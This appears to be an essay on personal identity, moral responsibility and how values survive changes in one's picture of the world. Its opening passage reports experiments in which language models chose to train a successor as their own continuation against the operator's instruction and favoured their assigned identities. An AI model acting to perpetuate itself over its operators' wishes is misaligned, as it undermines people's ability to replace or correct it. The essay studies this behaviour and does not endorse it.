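When asked to set up a more capable successor, the original models chose to train it as their own continuation in only 4% of answers, compared with 43% to 48% for the versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences. The scenario leaves the decision to the model and doesn't instruct it to choose either way, although Hao and Ho say that these choices went against the operator's instruction. In a related scenario, trained versions of three models chose nearly the same settings for an unrelated system's successor as for their own. So some of what looks like self-interest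 may be a general preference for keeping things as they are.

All of these were forced choices in imaginary situations. No model had access to its own weights or any way to copy itself, so the experiment measured the models' judgements rather than their actions. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once.

Role-playing may also explain the results. The AI company Anthropic describes language models as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. Models learn to write from human text, in which most characters don't want to die. A model that has learned to call its weights "I" may respond to a proposal to delete them as such a character would. In de Blanc's terms, the models already had something like the goal "I survive", and the extra training supplied a map from "I" to a particular thing. Lehr and colleagues tried to rule out role-playing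 by also telling models to be neutral and unbiased, which didn't change Gemini's preference for its assigned identity. Role-playing remains possible, since a character who prefers herself may sincerely try to be fair and fail.

A model can favour an identity whose description makes no sense. In a 2026 experiment, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, five models each received a description of what they were and then rated how much they would like to switch to other identities. Some descriptions contradicted themselves. The models generally preferred the coherent ones, but in 36 of 48 comparisons, a self-contradictory identity got the highest average rating from models that already had it, mainly because of GPT-4o and Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but sometimes made excuses for the ones in its own description, and the experimenter found no case in which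 it excused contradictions in the other descriptions. A model's answers can therefore favour its assigned identity even when the model has no workable account of what would count as its survival.

Parfit also reported caring more about other people, but the evidence for a similar effect in language models is weak. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a game in which each could keep points or put them into a shared pot. Each player received 10 points in each of 20 rounds, and the game multiplied the pot by 1.6 before dividing it equally. The researchers told some models that their opponent was "another AI agent", and others that it was a model with their own name. When instructed to put the common good first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if told that its opponent had its name than if told that it was another AI agent. When instructed to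 maximise its own score, it contributed 3.0 points more. These differences shrank to 0.5 points less and 0.1 more after the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating them every round.

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, tried a more Buddhist approach. They prompted GPT-4o to reflect on principles such as emptiness (the idea that concepts and goals are only approximate and depend on context) and non-duality (the idea that self and other aren't strictly separate). Its score on a safety benchmark improved, particularly when they combined the principles. But one of the principles was boundless care for all beings, and telling a model to care about everyone could make its answers safer without changing how it describes itself.

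## Keeping, revising or dropping a value after the world model changes

De Blanc asked how an agent could carry its old goal over to a new model of the world. People also have to ask whether the goal is still worth having, a question he didn't address. The woman who no longer believes in an inner self could attach her old concern to her body and memories, change what she cares about, or stop giving her own future any special importance.

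### Warmth and moving particles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, thinks people should normally keep a value when their model of the world changes. In *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, he proposes that if X turns out to be made of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. He compares this to the rule that a new scientific theory must still explain familiar observations. Astronomers who put the sun at the centre still have to explain why it seems to rise every morning. Likewise, someone who prefers a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it after learning what heat is.

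Yudkowsky imagines people who want the world to be warm for its own sake, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely feeling warm. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered movement of particles. When these people picture particles bumping into each other, they get no feeling of warmth, however fast the particles move. Some of them conclude that heat never existed and that their nerves have been fooling them.

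Yudkowsky thinks people who say "There is really no such thing as heat" have misunderstood the discovery that heat is moving particles. The moving particles are the heat, so warm water is as warm as it ever was. People's emotions respond to the picture of the world they were born with, in which warmth has no parts, so it isn't surprising that a picture of tiny billiard balls doesn't move them emotionally. He suggests that they imagine warmth whenever they imagine the particles. Their statement sounds like physics, but he thinks they are making a claim about value, that only heat without parts could be worth wanting, which no experiment could show.

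Yudkowsky concedes that his rule is no more consistent than the alternatives. Someone who has lost all feeling for warmth and doesn't want it back is consistent, and so is someone who values moving particles as other people value warmth. A confused person could resolve the confusion by becoming like either of them. Yudkowsky can appeal only to the feelings this person still has and to the thought that ending up valuing nothing isn't very sensible. He thinks it may be lucky that people can't rewrite their own emotions, because someone who has been talked out of caring about warmth still has the old feeling and may come back to it.

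This appeal works best when giving up the value would be a pure loss. The burglar's victim has feelings both for and against giving it up, since he may hate cruelty as much as burglary.

The rule seems to suit the woman with the pension. If her existence consists in a body, memories and intentions, she should by default care about these as she used to care about existing. Johnston reached a similar conclusion when he argued that Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing matters. But the rule doesn't always determine what the value should transfer to. Yudkowsky imagines people who also counted the heat of chilli peppers as valuable warmth. When they learned that chillies and fireplaces are hot in different ways, they would have to decide whether both kinds of heat were valuable. Bodily and psychological continuity present a similar choice. They go together in ordinary life, but the traveller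 who uses the teletransporter keeps only the psychological kind.

### Going back to an earlier feeling

Sometimes people tie a value to something that turns out not to exist. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, built a moral theory on the goodness of caloric, and then learned that there was no such fluid. Yudkowsky recommends that they go back to the good feelings they had about warmth before they heard of caloric, and attach those feelings to the moving particles that heat consists of. He recommends this over looking for the nearest substitute, perhaps electricity, or giving up on warmth. He gives similar advice to someone who thinks that "good" means "commanded by God" and then loses their faith.

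Reductionists have found nothing that the soul is made of, so it is more like caloric, the fluid once thought to explain heat, than like heat itself. A woman who wanted her soul to continue could go back to what she wanted before she had a theory of souls, such as seeing her grandchildren grow up. This is harder if Dharmakīrti was right that people need no teaching to believe in a self. Yudkowsky accepts that people can't go back to a time before their inborn feelings, so they must rescue those feelings as well as they can or give them up.

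Starting again from inborn feelings can also lose too much. Yudkowsky points out that believing God created all souls equal seems to have helped turn people against slavery. Babies have no opinion about slavery, so someone who kept only their inborn feelings might lose their opposition to it along with the theology. He raises this because he wants to know how a superintelligent AI should work out what a person would want if they knew all the facts. The AI could keep as much of the person's moral theory as possible or start again from their feelings, and he leaves the choice open.

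### Physical continuity and pain

In *Timeless Identity*, Yudkowsky argued that it makes no sense to care about physical continuity, because the lasting identity of individual particles has no place in physics. On his reading of quantum mechanics, there is no fact about whether an electron in your hand is the same one that was there yesterday. Dai (2012), in *Beware Selective Nihilism*, objected that pain and happiness don't appear in fundamental physics either. If we should stop caring about physical continuity for that reason, it seems that we should stop caring about them too. He uses the term "selective nihilism" for dropping one value in this way while keeping others that have the same defect.

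Dai thinks people naturally care about both physical and mental continuity. Most would be reluctant to use a teleporter that destroyed their bodies as it scanned them. They would also refuse a series of small physical changes that left them with a very different mind. He admits that nobody can define physical continuity exactly, and that people disagree about it in exotic cases. But they agree well enough about which object tomorrow is a continuation of which object today, and pain is no easier to define in terms of particles.

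Yudkowsky replied that he still cared about continuity, and that when the idea of lasting particles turned out to be nonsense, he had tried to move his concern to causal continuity or the continuity of a pattern. Dai answered that people may value several kinds of continuity at once. Someone who used to care about both body and mind, and now cares only about the pattern, may have lost a value without noticing.

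Yudkowsky also denied that the question was only about values. He wanted to know whether he would see the next moment or nothing at all if he stepped into a *Star Trek* transporter. Dai suggested thinking about other people instead, but Yudkowsky said he cared about what other people would see happen to themselves, which raises the same question. For Dai, the answer depends on what we count as the same person, just as whether an unheard falling tree makes a sound depends on what we mean by "sound". Parfit would agree that the traveller has nothing left to find out. Yudkowsky admitted that his thinking here was confused, and he had the familiar difficulty of giving up anticipation.

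Another commenter, Tyrrell McAllister, thought Dai was using the wrong test. McAllister argued that what matters is whether something reduces to fundamental things, not whether it is fundamental itself. Pain might reduce to physical events, as warmth reduces to the motion of particles, while the lasting identity of a particle might correspond to nothing. In that case, someone could consistently stop valuing lasting identity and still care about pain.

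Dai replied that even if physical continuity can't mean keeping the same fundamental particles, it could mean something else, and that Yudkowsky had stopped caring about it without ruling this out. Dai seems to be right about this gap. Labukt's argument about metabolism relies on measurements of how long proteins last in the brain, so we can usefully speak of the brain keeping or replacing its matter, whatever is true of electrons. This doesn't settle whether anyone should care about continuity in that sense.

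Some commenters doubted that people had ever valued physical continuity, since the writers and characters of *Star Trek* seem untroubled by the transporter. Carl Shulman answered that viewers probably see it as instant movement. He thought people would react very differently if the machine slowly burned the traveller to ashes and then grew a copy in a vat. They probably would, but people can be horrified by burning without caring about keeping the same matter.

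A commenter called Desrtopa gave the most direct answer to Dai's question about pain, arguing that grabbing a hot iron hurts the same whatever physicists discover, while someone whose atoms were gradually replaced would feel nothing strange about their hand. This is a good reason to be more confident about pain than about physical continuity. It doesn't show that physical continuity is worthless, though, because people care about many things they would never feel. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77% of the professional philosophers surveyed in 2020 said they would not enter, or leaned against entering, the "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives people whatever experiences they like.

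Dai advised people to keep all their apparent values until they understand ontological crises better. If they drop a value by mistake and live without it for long enough, they may never get it back. Following this advice does little harm in the case of the teletransporter, since nobody has built one, but it does more in the case of retribution, because prisoners serve extra years while the question remains open.

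### Three responses to the loss of libertarian free will

Yudkowsky wants to rescue moral responsibility, among other things. He thinks people feel that free will is very important to responsibility but can't define free will coherently, so they should attach that feeling of importance to something that could exist. As a test, he asks what someone would think if they had grown up knowing that the laws of physics govern everything people do, and nobody had told them to be upset about it.

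A compatibilist will expect someone who has always believed in determinism to blame burglars and excuse sleepwalkers, as most of us already do. A free will sceptic may expect that person to want burglars stopped but see no point in making them suffer. Each is probably attributing their own view to the imagined person. The thought experiment is still useful against the idea that determinism must be devastating, since someone who had always believed in it might find it unremarkable.

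The philosopher Manuel Vargas takes a position between compatibilism and scepticism, which he calls moderate revisionism. In *The Revisionist's Guide to Responsibility* (2005), he argues that the ordinary idea of responsibility is incompatibilist in some deep way, so if determinism is true, the man who thought the burglar could have walked past was mistaken. Vargas proposes correcting the idea and keeping most of what people do with it. He thinks we can justify a large share of our practices and attitudes without the mistake, and with more confidence than before.

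A standard compatibilist would tell the burglar's victim that he never needed libertarian free will to hold the burglar responsible. Vargas would say that the victim did rely on it, but can still hold the burglar responsible without it. In Yudkowsky's example, this is like admitting that people believed in caloric while pointing out that their houses are still warm.

In a later book, *Building Better Beings*, Vargas justified praise and blame by their effects in helping people recognise moral considerations and act on them. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it hard to distinguish his view from P. F. Strawson's, since Strawson also recommended ways for people to treat one another. In practice, it can be equally hard to distinguish from scepticism. Caruso and Pereboom, who are sceptics, also want to confront the burglar and help him reform. And if blame is justified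 by its good effects, it is hard to see how Vargas could support making the frail old murderer suffer when nobody would benefit. Some critics count this against him because ordinary ideas of responsibility include retribution, but a sceptic would say that retribution is exactly what he should remove from those ideas.

A sceptic who gave up desert merely because physicists never mention it, but kept kindness, would be a selective nihilist, since physicists never mention kindness either. A compatibilist might also object that showing nobody has libertarian free will doesn't show that nothing else could make a burglar deserve to suffer. Pereboom addresses this objection by using Professor Plum to argue that the abilities compatibilists ask for aren't enough for someone to deserve blame. McKenna disagrees, but their dispute is about whether Plum deserves blame, not about what is fundamental.

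A sceptic may not have to give up a value. Someone who would love to see a living dodo can learn that dodos are extinct and still think that seeing one would be wonderful. In the same way, the burglar's victim could accept that nobody is ultimately responsible for a crime and still believe that it would be good for anyone who was to suffer. He would then treat real burglars just as he would if he had dropped the value. His state of mind is odder than the dodo lover's if Galen Strawson is right that ultimate responsibility is impossible, because dodos once existed but such criminals never could have.

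### Two ways to use the words "free will"

Part of this disagreement may be about words. If most people have false beliefs about free will, we could say either that it doesn't exist or that it exists but isn't what they thought. Vargas (2015), in *Contested Terms and Philosophical Debates*, calls the first answer eliminativism and compares it with his own revisionism. He also discusses a proposal by Shaun Nichols, who helped study the Tibetan monastics, that both answers can be true.

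When people discover that a theory is false, they sometimes keep its terms and sometimes conclude that the things it described don't exist. Physicists kept the word "atom", which comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they learned to split atoms. But people who stopped believing in witchcraft concluded that there were no witches, rather than that witches were real but lacked magical powers. Nichols argues that more than one convention can determine what a term such as "free will" refers to. On a strict convention, free will has to fit the mistaken theory, so it doesn't exist. On a more liberal one, free will exists, but people were wrong about some of its features. The view is called discretionism because it leaves us some choice about which convention to use.

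This would explain how a judge could say in court that a thief acted of his own free will, and still agree with a sceptic over dinner that nobody has free will. The proposal is part of a larger project. According to a review of Nichols's book *Bound* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks familiar debates about free will arise because philosophers overlook the psychological origins of their intuitions.

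Caruso argues in *Free Will Eliminativism* that we should still prefer to say that free will doesn't exist, even if Nichols is right about reference in general. He thinks "free will" differs from other terms in mistaken theories, such as "atom", because the experience of acting freely helps to fix what it refers to, and nobody has a comparable experience of being an atom. If choosing feels like using a power that earlier causes don't determine, someone who uses "free will" for anything less may be talking about something else.

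In *Why we should(n't) be discretionists about free will*, Kelly McCormick questions whether Nichols can consistently hold both that the two sides' claims are true and that this removes their apparent disagreement. In a later book, *The Problem of Blame*, McCormick rejects Caruso's argument and uses Nichols's account to defend keeping the idea of free will.

Even if Nichols is right, choosing a convention won't settle how to treat the burglar. A sceptic and a compatibilist could agree to use different words for the two ideas and still disagree about whether the burglar deserves to suffer. Parfit's slogan that what matters is reality, not how we describe it, seems right here.

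### Whether people who share a metaphysics share values

If a change in metaphysical belief determined what people ought to value, we might expect philosophers who agree about metaphysics to agree about values. PhilPapers surveyed 1,785 philosophers in 2020. The table shows the percentage of respondents to each question who accepted or leaned towards each listed answer. Some chose more than one answer, and others chose none of those listed.

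| Question | Answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| What is personal identity? | Psychological view 44%, biological view 19%, further-fact view 15% | 1,615 |
| Would you survive a teletransporter that uses new matter? | Survival 35%, death 40% | 1,575 |
| Would you survive replacement of your brain by a digital copy? | Survival 27%, death 54% | 1,016 |
| Would you choose immortality? | Yes 45%, no 41% | 1,113 |
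| Do people have free will? | Compatibilism 59%, libertarianism 19%, no free will 11% | 1,758 |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | Permissible 18%, impermissible 75% | 1,122 |

At least 150 of the 705 philosophers who favoured the psychological view of identity did not choose survival in the teletransporter case, since only 555 people of any view did. This is surprising because the teletransporter preserves all of a person's psychology. These philosophers may think that psychological continuity needs its normal cause, as the stricter versions of Relation R require. People who agree on the general theory can therefore disagree about whether the teletransporter would kill them, even before they consider whether that matters.

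About 843 philosophers in the survey opposed the death penalty, but only 197 of all respondents denied free will, so at least three-quarters of the opponents were not free will sceptics. They must have had other reasons, such as the risk of executing an innocent person. Sceptics can't use the death penalty to show that their view matters in practice if most people who believe in free will already oppose the death penalty.

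Metaphysical views tend to go together. For the 2009 survey, PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* lists a correlation of 0.23 between libertarian free will and the further-fact view. Links to moral and political views were weaker. From the same data, the economics website Econlib reported a correlation of −0.19 between libertarian free will and consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong. This accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Parfit and the sceptics might expect a negative correlation, but religion could explain some of it, since philosophers who believe in God are much more likely to believe in libertarian free will.

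Daily Nous' *What Predicts Professional Philosophers' Views?* describes later research in which libertarian free will and the further-fact view fell into a group of beliefs that included belief in God. This group had little connection with personality or wellbeing. If giving up the further fact usually brought the relief that Parfit described, philosophers who had given it up might be noticeably happier than those who hadn't. They don't seem to be, although the comfort that believers get from religion could hide a difference.

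These surveys record what philosophers think, but not how much they care about their own futures or about other people. Only 23% of those invited in 2020 completed the survey, and nobody tracked whether philosophers changed their metaphysical views before they changed their values. Disagreements between people who share a metaphysical view are better evidence of which questions about values that view doesn't settle.

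Reductionists disagree a great deal about how their view should affect what people care about. Parfit drew a consoling conclusion about survival and Labukt a depressing one, while Johnston, who accepted reductionism for the sake of argument, saw no need to change everyday concern. None of them thinks a soul is at stake, but they disagree about whether a fact can matter if it consists in other facts, and about how important it is to keep the same physical material.

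Smilansky and Pereboom are both sceptics about free will, and both reject basic desert. Their disagreement over whether to keep punishment is mainly about how people would behave if they stopped believing in desert, which is a question for psychologists and historians.

### Which values would survive better theories

In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks more generally whether people's values would become more or less alike as their understanding of the world improved. If people who started with very different values ended up with similar ones, Ngo would count this as something like moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. If people who started with nearly the same values ended up far apart, he would count it as anti-realism. He has defended the anti-realist end of this spectrum elsewhere.

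In one of Ngo's examples, an egoist cares only about their own pleasure, and a utilitarian cares about everybody's. Both come to accept Parfit's view that personal identity is a matter of degree. The utilitarian's values need little revision, but Ngo thinks a reasonable egoist would start to care somewhat about people who are "partially them", and so move closer to the utilitarian.

The egoist could easily respond in other ways, though. Their own later selves are the future people most closely connected to them, so caring in proportion to connectedness could leave them as selfish as before and less patient, like the boy who smokes. If Labukt persuaded them, they might care about little beyond the next few months. The giving experiments by Bartels and colleagues also suggested weaker concern for a later self rather than stronger concern for others.

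In Ngo's other example, two people make sacrifices to avoid coercing anyone. Both come to think of themselves as many parts that want different things, such as a career, a family or a clear conscience. One decides that guilt is a way for one part to coerce the rest, and becomes less strict about morality. The other decides that only coercing other people was ever wrong. They began with the same value and accepted the same new theory, and neither has obviously made a mistake.

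Ngo also worries that many values depend on rough concepts that a better theory would replace. Someone opposed to betting may learn that every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet, and then find it hard to say what they are against. They could reply that they only ever objected to gambling, not to everyday decisions such as buying groceries. Compatibilists can similarly answer sceptics about free will that ordinary excuses only ever applied to special cases.

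Changes to people's world models could bring their values together only if some ways of revising values are unreasonable. Otherwise, a person could respond to any discovery by pretending that the old theory was true. Ngo thinks it is irrational to call "soul" a meaningless idea and still value people's souls. But he notes that we judge what is rational using ideas such as belief and preference, which may need revising too. He is more hopeful that people's standards of rationality would converge than that their moral values would.

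One of Ngo's reasons is that irrational people lose by their own standards, and lose more as the stakes grow. Suppose two people care only about wealth, and one discounts the future by 1% a year more than the other. After a century, the more patient one might be about twice as rich, which the other could dismiss. After a thousand years, the gap would be about 20,000-fold, and Ngo thinks only a much more unreasonable person could dismiss that. But this argument assumes that the person who discounts today is the one who ends up poor. Someone who discounts because they expect to have almost nothing in common with whoever is alive in a thousand years can accept the arithmetic but deny that the loss will be theirs.
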